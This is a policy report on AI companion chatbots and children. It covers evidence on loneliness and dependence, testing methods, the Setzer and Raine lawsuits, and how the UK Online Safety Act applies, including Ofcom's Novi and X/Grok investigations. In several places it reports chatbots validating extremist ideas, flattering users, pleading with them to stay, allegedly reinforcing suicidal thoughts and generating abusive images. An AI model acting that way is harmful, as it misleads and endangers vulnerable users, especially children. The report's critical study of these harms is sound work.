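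Even a hardened belief may never lead to violence. An article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, discusses chatbots that imitate murderers and finds no reason to assume that using them generally leads directly to violence. It compares them with violent video games, which don't make the average player more violent. The comparison is reasonable for the average user, but it doesn't rule out rare exceptions. Dukić and colleagues describe the man behind the 2021 Windsor attack, who formed a long relationship with a Replika "girlfriend" and came to see killing Queen Elizabeth II as a moral act. They don't claim that the chatbot advocated terrorism, and one case can't show what the man would have done without it. A boy who learns to despise the girls in his class has also harmed them, and perhaps himself, even if he is never violent.

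The biggest gap in the evidence is how often children have conversations like these. ISD's analysts were adults playing people with extremist interests, whereas most children ask chatbots about homework or hobbies. The closest match to a child is the user at the earliest stage, who is only curious or aggrieved. Conversations at that stage produced 23 of the 54 high-risk replies from mainstream chatbots, more than either later stage, and a quarter of replies at that stage were uncritical validation. A rejected teenager who asks a companion chatbot why girls are so cruel could start such a conversation without any interest in extremism. But nobody has counted how many do, so the one-in-thirty figure can't be used to estimate how many children are at risk.

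### What testing whole conversations would require

Dukić and colleagues recommend safety tests that run over many messages, and monitoring after a product's release. Researchers can't steer real children into conversations that might hurt them, so an adult or a language model has to play the child in these tests. A model would imitate a 12-year-old based on its training data, and researchers would have to check its messages against real conversations, which families would need to agree to share.

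The conversations would also have to be much longer than those in existing studies. De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye after four exchanges, from a new account or in a fresh chat, and ISD stopped at ten prompts. That leaves little time for a companion's memory to affect the conversation. A realistic test of Robin would cover several simulated weeks, with saved notes and notifications switched on.

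Conversations are harder to score than single messages, because an average can hide the cases that matter. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looked for signs of unhealthy reliance across whole transcripts. Users expressed distress about their bond with the AI 27 times, all in two of the 72 transcripts. Two people seem to have been very unhappy, but the average of about 0.4 instances per transcript makes the problem look trivial.

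Sycophancy is easier to score if testers describe the quarrel twice, in separate conversations, once as Maya and once as Ella. A chatbot that tells each girl that she is right and the other is wrong has failed, and the testers don't have to decide whose fault the quarrel was.

Rare failures take many repetitions to find. ISD held 18 conversations with each system. A chatbot that produces a high-risk reply in 15% of conversations would have about a 5% chance of producing none in 18 (0.85^18 = 0.05). The absence of high-risk replies from ChatGPT and Claude is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence would take about 300 conversations without a high-risk reply, and the company would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model or the persona.

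Testing before release cannot reveal that a particular child has asked for reassurance every night since September. A service can detect that only by analysing the child's conversations over time, which requires keeping some record of them. Character.AI's archive shows how sensitive such records can be and what can happen to them when a company runs out of money.

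## Whether company from a chatbot eases or deepens loneliness

Talking to a chatbot often makes adults feel less lonely straight afterwards. Trials lasting several weeks have not shown that this leads to a lasting improvement, and in one, people became slightly less lonely when they stopped using AI. There is much less evidence about children.

### Relief, lasting change and dependence

Relief is a fall in loneliness between the start of a conversation and its end. Suppose Maya rates her loneliness at 7 out of 10 when she opens the app and 4 when she closes it. If she is back at 7 every evening until Christmas, Robin has given her relief every night but no lasting change. Her starting figure could even gradually rise to 8 while the nightly relief continued.

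Researchers measure lasting change by giving people the same questionnaire weeks apart. They usually report the result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A fall of 0.1 standard deviations is small. If scores follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the middle of the group to being less lonely than 54% of it.

Heavy use means many hours or messages. Dependence means that someone struggles to stop, is distressed without the chatbot, or wants it more and more while enjoying it less. A boy who spends every Saturday writing a pirate story with an AI character, then forgets about it on holiday, is a heavy user but not dependent. A girl who talks to a companion for ten minutes a night and can't sleep when the app is down may be dependent even though she uses it very little.

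### The arguments for benefit and harm

The case that companion chatbots help is strongest for people who have nobody to talk to, or who can't face the people they have. Gareth John, a trustee of the British education organisation Thoughtful, argues in a blog post with the same title as Ofcom's paper, *Artificial Intimacy*, that teenagers want help without being a burden, and that a companion lets them vent at any hour without getting irritated. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) lists practice at social skills among the hopes for companions. The Autonomy Institute adds that they are cheap and can comfort people who might otherwise have no support.

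On the other side, the Stanford researcher Yutong Zhang has called AI companionship a "social snack", if not junk food, because it relieves loneliness briefly but lacks what people need for long-term emotional health. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) adds that loneliness, like hunger, pushes people to seek what they need, so a companion that dulls the feeling may keep them from looking for other people. John shares some of this worry and fears that teenagers will get less practice at resolving conflicts and coping with rejection.

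Much of the disagreement is about what the person would otherwise have done. If Maya would have spent the evening crying in her room, she loses little by spending half an hour with Robin. If she would have rung her cousin, she misses a conversation with someone who might have invited her round on Saturday. Both could happen in the same week. A study could therefore find an average effect near zero even if chatbots help some people and harm others.

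### Short-term relief

The best-known evidence that chatbots ease loneliness is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a paper from Harvard by De Freitas and three co-authors. It began as a working paper in 2024 and appeared in the Journal of Consumer Research in 2026. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, which lasted a week, the companion kept reducing loneliness from day to day. Feeling heard explained more of the reduction than the chatbot's performance did.

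The experiment overstates how well chatbots compare with human company, because the human in it was a stranger who couldn't become a friend. That conversation offered only the part of human company that a chatbot imitates best. A week is also too short to show whether people start seeing less of their friends.

### Trials lasting several weeks

In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI published *How AI and human behaviors shape psychosocial effects of extended chatbot use*, a four-week trial with 981 adults. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Voice seemed better than text at easing loneliness at first, but its advantage faded among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

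That last result may reflect lonelier people talking for longer, since the researchers chose the voice and the topic but participants decided how long to talk. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether a month with one is better or worse than a month without.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted to Replika every day for three weeks with people who played word games instead. De Freitas's summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* says that, among 183 people, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with others. People who wanted to connect socially tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way tended to report larger effects on their dealings with others. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more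 habit-forming than Replika.

With about 91 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between groups is roughly 0.29 standard deviations (1.96 × √(1/91 + 1/91)). Adjusting for people's initial loneliness would narrow it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect in either direction, but it could easily have missed a small one.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial for Oxford University and the AI Security Institute, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how much a chatbot behaved like someone trying to befriend the user. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to joking, simulating emotion, claiming lived experience and showing interest in the user. They made five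 versions of the same model, from cold and formal to extremely warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern.

The participants were 2,028 UK adults, the same group in which the Institute found that a third had used AI for emotional purposes. Each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal topics, and the others discussed UK policy.

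The warm versions lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, extra warmth had at most a very small effect on a combined score for loneliness and social connection, which was 0.04 standard deviations better with the warm versions (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). Letting the model remember earlier conversations made no detectable difference to the score, which is surprising given how much Robin's notes contribute to the impression of friendship.

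After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused direct harm. The emotional group had about the same emotional health as people who had talked to the AI only once, while the policy group had improved. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single conversation, so that comparison is weaker than the others.

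In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. They worked about the same hours, and their general mood did not detectably improve. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended.

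Few of these people had been using ChatGPT for company. 84% used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared dealt with relationships or personal reflection. The most likely explanation is that AI had been replacing small requests to other people. During the ban, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. If something similar happens to children, the concern applies to many more than the 9% of child users who seek company. A child who asks ChatGPT about fractions might otherwise have asked a classmate, and the two might have gone on to talk about the weekend.

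The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those giving up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus. In that group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after allowing for the dropouts. They also found that the effect was larger for people who had held their ChatGPT accounts longer, but no different for people who used it for more hours a day, which fits poorly with the idea that more use means more loneliness.

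The trials conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they compared different things.

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and co-authors (Harvard) | Up to a week | Companion or other activities | Lower after talking to the companion |
| MIT and OpenAI | Four weeks | Text or voice, and type of topic | Early advantage for voice, fading with heavy use |
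| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Three weeks | Replika or word games | No overall effect |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | No detectable difference in the combined social score |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | 0.10 standard deviations lower without AI, and 0.16 lower two weeks later |

No trial in the table took people who had chosen a companion chatbot and randomly assigned half of them to give it up. That comparison would matter most to Maya's parents.

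### Wanting it more and enjoying it less

Kirk and colleagues also looked for early signs of dependence by measuring "liking" and "wanting" separately. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Over the same month, they became sadder about conversations ending, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, so their sadness may not have been the kind that can be part of a healthy friendship. People were most attached to the moderately warm versions and were put off by the warmest.

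Wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants. About a quarter would show this pattern if each measure rose or fell at random, so the figure does not show that 23% became dependent. The difference between the groups is more informative. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when warmth was combined with emotional topics.

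Dependence should be easiest to see when an AI companion suddenly stops working. The AI Security Institute examined posts made during service outages in a large Reddit community for AI companion users. Negative posts surged, and some users described what they called withdrawal, including anxiety, low mood and disturbed sleep. An outage affects all users at once, regardless of how they already felt, so it very probably caused the surge.

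It is unclear how many users felt this way. People who weren't bothered don't post about it, and the members of such a community are likely to be unusually keen. Video-game players also complain loudly when a server fails. The posts are good evidence that some people rely on their companions, but we can't tell from them whether those people were more or less lonely before they found the app.

### Why companion users are lonelier

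Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier. Most companion users had at least one strong in-person friendship, as did about 93% of everyone surveyed. Even if the remaining 7% had all used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users.

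A link between chatbot companions and loneliness could arise because chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people seek them out, or because something else causes both. Gallup's researchers said they could not distinguish between these explanations from their findings.

If lonely teenagers are more likely to try a chatbot companion, users can be more than twice as likely as non-users to be lonely even when the companion has no effect. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and half of the lonely teenagers and a quarter of the others try a companion. Of the 300 users, 100 are lonely (33%), compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14%). If the companion helped 20 of the lonely users stop being lonely, 27% of users would still be lonely, compared with 14% of non-users.

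Lonely people do seek out chatbots. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), most of the American children in a recent survey said they used chatbots for homework help and when they were stressed, lonely or anxious. De Freitas cites a survey of students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely, a much higher rate than among comparable students.

A third factor could also explain both loneliness and chatbot use. A move to a new town, for example, leaves a teenager with fewer friends and more time at home with a phone. Gallup found that young people with no strong friendships of any kind were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, even after allowing for age, gender, country and their relationship with their parents. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) describes an international study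 that linked young people's wellbeing more closely to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. Researchers who ignored such factors in a survey could blame a chatbot for the effects of an unhappy home.

Research that follows people over time gives some support to the idea that AI companions cause loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This is better evidence than a single survey because it shows the order of events. But someone sliding into depression might talk to a chatbot more and then withdraw from friends, without the chatbot causing the withdrawal. The study also lost 63% of its original participants, and its statistical correction for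 this depends on assumptions about the people who left.

An earlier study by Zhang, published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, found that people who confided most in their AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, particularly if they had few people to talk to. SmarterArticles takes this as a sign that confiding in AI lowers wellbeing, but the link may also arise because unhappy people have more to confide. Zhao and colleagues, who include Zhang, say that observational studies like this one can't separate the effect of AI from pre-existing differences between users.

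More than one explanation may be true. Maya could turn to Robin because Ella has stopped speaking to her, and then have less reason to make up with Ella. A single survey would record only that she was lonely and had a companion.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Two deaths in the United States have shaped much of the public debate. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 and had talked extensively to characters on Character.AI, died by suicide in 2024. His mother sued, alleging that Character.AI had drawn him into a harmful emotional relationship and failed to protect him when he was in danger. Adam Raine, who was 16 and had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide in 2025. His parents also sued, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family.

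OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the lawsuit Setzer's mother had brought against them, along with several others. A settlement ends a dispute without a court deciding what caused the death. There is no serious doubt that both boys used the chatbots extensively. The claim that either would have lived without them remains an allegation, although John, like many commentators, presents the deaths as a consequence of products designed to build attachment.

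A single transcript can show that a chatbot answered a suicidal child dangerously. In that case a safeguard failed, and the company should fix it whether or not the answer changed the outcome. But one case can't show how often such failures happen. The fact that a child used a chatbot before dying also means little by itself, because most British children use chatbots, so most teenagers who come to any kind of harm will have used one recently.

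In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, around 3% said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Their accounts deserve to be taken as seriously as the families' accounts of harm, but neither set of accounts can show what would have happened without the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of a warmer chatbot on average emotional health, but they point out that a study of the general population may miss serious harm to vulnerable people.

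### A study that could settle the question for children

All the trials described above tested adults. Their results may not apply to a 12-year-old, who is still learning how to make friends and has less say over whom they see. The Gallup survey included people as young as 15, and the American survey included younger children, but neither can establish cause and effect.

Researchers could recruit children who already use a chatbot for company and assign them at random to keep using it, stop for a school term, or stop and join a regular activity with other children. This would avoid giving chatbots to lonely children to see whether they get worse, which would be hard to justify. The third group would help to show whether the chatbot itself does harm or only takes up time that children could have spent with friends. Some children might be giving up their main source of comfort, so every child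 would need an adult to turn to and the freedom to drop out.

The researchers would need to measure loneliness several times over at least a year, separately from the relief children feel after a conversation. They should also record how much time the children spend with friends and how the children cope when they can't use the chatbot. Usage records could confirm which children had stopped using it, without the researchers reading any conversations.

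The study would have to be large. For a standard 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about this many children:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

If the effect were 0.1, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the study would need 1,568 children per group, or about 3,100 in total, rising to about 3,900 if a fifth dropped out. Adjusting for how lonely each child was at the start might halve the number, but the third group would raise it again, as would separate results for primary-age children and teenagers. Only about 7% of online children use a chatbot for company, so finding 3,900 of them through an ordinary survey would require screening more than 50,000.

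Even a trial of that size could not settle whether companions contribute to suicides. If none of 1,568 children came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 500, and suicide among children is far rarer than that. Researchers would need to compare the chatbot use of young people who had died by suicide, or come close to it, with that of similar young people who had not. The companies hold most of the records for such a study, and linking those records to health data would require strict privacy protections and, wherever possible, the families' consent.

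## Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

Whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on what the product can do, not on how much it seems like a friend or how attached its users are. Many one-to-one companion chatbots are therefore outside the Act, while a shopping assistant that searches several websites may be covered.

### The test

In its December 2025 explainer, Ofcom describes three kinds of service to which the Act applies. The Act covers a chatbot that is one of these services or forms part of one:

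- a user-to-user service, on which people can share images, videos, messages, comments or data with other people
- a search service, which lets people search more than one website or database
- a service that publishes pornographic images, video or audio, including through a chatbot.

The Act covers a chatbot if its users can interact with anyone other than the chatbot, if it searches multiple websites or databases for its replies, or if it can generate pornographic content.

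Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as an internet service on which one user "may" encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared there. A site can therefore qualify even if hardly anyone looks at what other people post. The company doesn't have to be British, because the service needs only to have links with the UK, as Woodhouse explains in *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing.

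### What the laws of 2026 changed

Two relevant Acts became law on 29 April 2026. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of "AI services" to commit or facilitate certain crimes. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains that an AI service is any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, which would include practically every chatbot. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets ministers require specified internet services to restrict children's access to the whole service or to particular features.

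These powers allow changes to the rules but did not themselves change them, so a chatbot outside the Online Safety Act on 28 April was still outside it on 30 April. In July 2026, the government's official table of amendments, *Changes to Legislation Results*, listed the two powers but no amendment to section 3, which contains the definitions.

Ministers could have used the powers since then, but two later descriptions of the Act suggest that they haven't extended it to all chatbots. Woodhouse's briefing, published in October, lists no separate category for them. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, told Parliament on 16 November that the Act places duties on "regulated user-to-user and search services". His summary left out pornography services, which the Act covers, but leaving out a new set of duties for every chatbot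 would have been a large omission. The test in Ofcom's explainer therefore appears to be the law in December 2026.

### Six products

The table applies the test to six products.

| Product | Position under the Act | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| A site where users publish characters they have made | Covered | One user can talk to a character that another user made |
| An assistant with web search | Probably covered, at least when it searches | It searches many websites |
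| A one-to-one companion without search | Not covered | Its users meet only the company's own chatbot |
| The same companion with explicit pictures or audio | Covered, but mainly for age checks | It generates pornographic content |
| The same companion with explicit text only | Probably not covered | Ofcom's description of pornography services names images, video and audio |
| A chatbot inside a social network | Covered | It is part of a user-to-user service |

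**User-made characters.** In autumn 2024, users of a chatbot platform made characters that imitated two dead British girls. Molly Russell took her own life at 14 after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm online, and two teenagers murdered Brianna Ghey when she was 16. Ofcom responded on 8 November with its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), which also referred to Sewell Setzer's death.

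The persona of such a character is clearly user-generated content, because one user writes it and others encounter it. The replies are less obvious, since no user wrote them. Ofcom said in the letter that if people can make chatbots and offer them to other users, whatever those chatbots produce also counts as user-generated content. Otherwise a site would be responsible for the persona but not for the character's replies. Private characters are a harder case. The site is still a user-to-user service because of its public characters, but only the maker can encounter a private one.

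Ofcom could only warn companies at that point, because the Act's safety duties did not begin to take effect until March 2025.

**An assistant with web search.** The same letter said AI tools count as search services if they "enable the search of more than one website and/or database", according to the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru. ChatGPT, which Ofcom has called an AI search chatbot, appears to meet that description. But Mark Bunting, a senior Ofcom official, said in November 2025 that the regulator was still approaching such chatbots "case by case", according to *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (Figueiredo, 2025).

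The Online Safety Act may cover some of an assistant's answers and not others, depending on whether the assistant searches the internet. If Maya asks when the ice rink closes, the assistant will probably look it up. If she asks why Ella is ignoring her, it can answer without searching. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) quotes an Ofcom statement that images and videos a chatbot creates "without it searching the internet are not generally in scope". That statement was only about images and videos. If the same reasoning applies to text, the Act's duties would apply to the answer about the ice rink but not to the advice about Ella. This matters a good deal for companionship, because people use assistants for emotional purposes more often than any other type of AI.

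Robin, the one-to-one companion in the earlier example, is outside the Act if the company wrote the character, users can't share anything with each other, and the app neither searches the web nor produces pornography. Robin's memory doesn't change this, because looking up the app's own notes about Maya is hard to describe as letting her search several websites or databases.

A small change to the app could bring it within the Act. If the company added a public gallery where users posted their conversations, the app would become a user-to-user service. If Robin could search several websites for football scores, the app would probably become a search service. A company could also remove a feature to avoid the Act, even if the feature had nothing to do with the risk to Maya.

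Other laws still apply to such a company. The Crime and Policing Act, for example, created offences of making or supplying tools that generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of real people. According to Osborne Clarke, these offences apply to companies as well as individuals, whether or not the tool is a user-to-user service.

**Erotic chat.** If Robin can send explicit pictures or audio, the company must use highly effective age assurance to keep children away from them. Ofcom's wording suggests that a companion limited to explicit text is outside the Act, because it refers specifically to "pornographic images, video or audio" when describing the services that the Act covers, but only to "pornographic content" when describing the chatbots that fall outside. If so, a chatbot could describe a sexual act to a 12-year-old in detail without the company breaching this rule,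 although the rule would apply if the chatbot generated even one picture of the act.

The pornography rule is also narrow. It requires age checks, but a company whose app Ofcom regulates only under this rule does not have to assess whether the chatbot might encourage self-harm. The company could take the app outside the Act's scope by removing the pornographic pictures, and could then admit teenagers.

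**A chatbot inside a social network.** The Act covers Snapchat's My AI because it is part of an app where people share messages and pictures. If someone posts one of its replies for friends to see, Ofcom treats the post like one a person wrote.

### Two Robins

The test can give different results for two chatbots that a child could not tell apart. Suppose Maya's classmate Priya also talks to a chatbot called Robin, with the same persona as Maya's. The company that runs Maya's app wrote her Robin, but Priya found hers on a site where users publish their own characters. Both companies use the same language model, so the two Robins give much the same replies.

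One night both girls write that they want to hurt themselves, and both chatbots encourage it. Because a stranger wrote the persona of Priya's Robin, the company behind it must have systems designed to prevent children from encountering such content, and Ofcom can investigate whether those systems are good enough. The company behind Maya's Robin has no such duty under the Act, and Ofcom cannot make it change anything.

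### What a covered service has to do

User-to-user services have the most extensive duties. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets out the main ones. Since March 2025, companies have had to assess the risk of illegal content on their services and protect users from it. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to do the same for content that is harmful to children.

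A risk assessment is a written examination of how a service could expose its users to harm. Ofcom can reject an assessment it finds inadequate. It rejected Snapchat's and found the first revision inadequate too. Snapchat's next version committed the company to a broad range of safety measures, according to SCL. For a site where users publish chatbot characters, a sensible assessment would cover the possibility that someone publishes one imitating a dead child.

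The company must then act on the risks it has found. For the most serious kinds of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, it must take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it. It must also take down any illegal content swiftly once it learns of it. The Crime and Policing Act added a 48-hour limit for removing reported intimate images.

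Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from content that is legal but harmful. Woodhouse lists content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, content that depicts or encourages serious violence, and bullying. These duties concern a company's systems, so a single harmful reply to a child doesn't prove a breach, although it might well prompt Ofcom to ask why the systems didn't prevent it.

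Highly effective age assurance is the standard of age check the Act requires for pornography and the other content most harmful to children. A check of photo identification can meet it, as can software that estimates a person's age from their face, but a box that says "I am over 18" doesn't.

Most of these duties are about content, so they cover some chatbot harms much better than others. If Priya's Robin encourages an eating disorder, the reply falls into one of the Act's categories, but no category obviously applies if Robin tells her every night for two months that her friends don't deserve her, or pleads with her not to log off. A company could therefore comply with its duties on harmful content and still run a companion that is sycophantic or hard to leave. Ofcom might be able to argue that such a pattern makes one of the listed harms more likely, but a company could reasonably reply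 that flattery and pleading are not on the list.

The newest codes of practice have the same emphasis. On 16 November Murray laid amendments to four codes before Parliament, along with a new code on technology that looks for illegal content. One measure is hash matching, in which software compares material on a service with a database of known illegal material. This works well when people keep sharing the same abusive photograph, but it is of little use against a chatbot, because a chatbot usually writes a new sentence each time. Ofcom also recommends technology that detects previously unidentified abuse images, but this too is for images, not conversations.

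### Fines and court orders

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Qualifying revenue is, broadly, what the company earns around the world from its regulated services. The percentage becomes the higher limit once that revenue passes £180 million:

£18 million / 0.10 = £180 million

The fixed £18 million limit can therefore be much harsher for a small company. The maximum fine for a companion app that earns £20 million a year is 90% of its revenue, compared with 10% for a social network that earns £20 billion. Character.AI's platform recently sold at auction for just over $32 million, so a fine of £18 million could plausibly close a business of that size. A proportionate fine would usually be far below these maximums.

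A fine may have little effect on a company with no money or staff in the UK. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block access to it in the UK. The court can make such an order only if it is appropriate and proportionate for preventing significant harm to people in the UK. Losing its payment provider might be worse than a fine for a companion app that relies on subscriptions.

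Before it can fine a company, Ofcom must gather evidence, using legal powers to demand information if necessary. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the rules, it issues a provisional notice explaining why. The company can then respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom has already fined some platforms for failing to protect users from illegal content and pornography, according to Woodhouse.

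Parents can complain to Ofcom about a chatbot, and Ofcom can use the complaint as evidence about a regulated service, but it cannot resolve individual complaints.

### The Novi investigation

On 15 January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, the company behind the AI character companion site Joi.com. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026), Novi may not have used highly effective age assurance to keep children from pornography, and may not have carried out and recorded a children's access assessment, which is how a company works out whether children are likely to use its service.

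The Act has one set of age-check rules for companies that publish their own pornography and another for user-to-user services, where users share it. Ofcom is investigating Novi under section 12, which belongs to the second set, so it evidently regards Joi.com as more than a private conversation between a customer and the company's chatbot. Ofcom's notice doesn't identify the feature that makes Joi.com a user-to-user service, but a library of characters made by users would be enough.

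Ofcom still listed the investigation as open in June 2026, with no provisional decision. Even a finding against Novi would establish only that a companion site with pornography has to check ages properly. It would not address the conversations themselves, or companions that don't offer sexual content.

### The investigation into X and Grok

Ofcom opened its investigation into the social network X on 12 January, three days before the Novi case. This followed widespread reports that people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, on X to create and share sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Because Grok is also available as a separate product, Ofcom had also asked xAI what it was doing to protect UK users, and was considering whether the company had compliance problems of its own under the Act.

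On 3 February Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, describes this as an acknowledgement that Ofcom lacked the powers to act against Grok's "nudification tool". If someone uses Grok within X to make and post an abusive image, the Act's duties on illegal content apply to X. If they make the image in xAI's separate Grok product, without a web search, those duties generally don't apply to xAI. X's duties would apply if the person then posted the image there, but only after it had been made.

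The result embarrassed the government enough to influence the law. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records that in April the minister Sarah Jones named Grok when she explained to the Commons why ministers wanted a power to bring unregulated chatbots into the Act.

The investigation into X continued. In February and March, Ofcom planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices. On 14 October it announced that it would focus on whether X had protected people in the UK from illegal content. Ofcom had found that users who had not proved they were adults could still, in certain circumstances, access some age-gated pornography on X. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X made changes immediately, and Ofcom stopped pursuing the part of the case about children's safety.

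In that decision, Ofcom made no finding on whether X had complied with its duties to children and said it might return to the question if new information emerged. It was still gathering evidence on illegal content and expected to publish another update before the end of 2026. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the rules, it will next issue a provisional notice.

The narrower investigation is likely to finish sooner, but it will be a less useful guide to how the Act protects children who use chatbots, because it concerns images that are illegal whoever makes them. Neither this case nor the Novi case tests what a company must do about a chatbot that discourages a lonely 14-year-old from seeing friends.

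### What Ofcom has said about its own role

In the December 2025 explainer, Ofcom acknowledged reports of chatbots encouraging people to harm themselves or take their own lives, but said it could act only on harms the Act covers. It added that it was supporting the government as ministers considered possible changes.

Ofcom's November 2026 research did not change that position, at least in the summaries published with it. Ofcom announced no rule, investigation or timetable for companions in its summary of either *Artificial Intimacy* or the survey.

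Ofcom can study companions more freely than it can regulate them. In its *Transparency notice* (2026), published in June, it said it was researching AI chatbot services in connection with its duties under the Act. For related research on social media and video-sharing services, it planned to set up accounts for fictional users aged 13 to 17 and record what the services showed them. The same method could show how a companion answers a child who says goodbye. If the companion was outside the Act, Ofcom could publish the answer and pass it to ministers, but could not order the company to change the companion's response.

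In October Ofcom also published its first *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), which the Act requires at least every three years. Ofcom's summary of the report doesn't mention chatbots. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), its chair, Baroness Keeley, said on 3 November that a recent Ofcom report, probably this one, showed no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties came into force. She didn't mention chatbots when she referred to the report.

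That is a discouraging early result for the services the Act already covers, though nine months is a short time for companies to redesign their products and for a survey to detect the difference. It is not evidence about one-to-one companions, because Ofcom was measuring the effect of duties that have never applied to them.

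## Whether and how the law should reach AI companions

By early December 2026 ministers had decided that the law should cover AI companions but had not yet made most of the rules. Parliament gave ministers powers in April. In June and July they promised to keep under-18s away from sexual chatbots, to make every chatbot deal with illegal content and to make children take breaks from chatbots. None of this directly addresses a companion that flatters a child every night or pleads with them to stay.

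### What ministers proposed and enacted in 2026

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had told MPs that she was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with AI tools, according to the law firm CMS. On 2 March 2026 her department opened a national consultation on children's lives online. According to CMS, it asked whether chatbots should have a minimum age and how age limits on chatbots or some of their features would affect children. The department was concerned that children confide in AI systems and credit them with empathy, but it admitted that the effects were "not fully known", LBC reported. The consultation received 116,211 responses.

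On 18 March the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, passed in April, gave ministers the power to extend it to illegal AI-generated content. Clyde & Co also refers to a new offence of making or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, but Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes narrower offences aimed at image generators, which fit the government's position better. On either account, the offences do not cover a companion's friendly conversation.

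Kendall announced the first measures on chatbots on 15 June, along with a ban on social media for under-16s. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a progress statement, said that services whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships would have to exclude under-18s. Children could still use general-purpose assistants, but users who wanted sexually explicit features would have to prove they were adults. The department acknowledged growing evidence about emotionally manipulative design but was still considering what to do about it.

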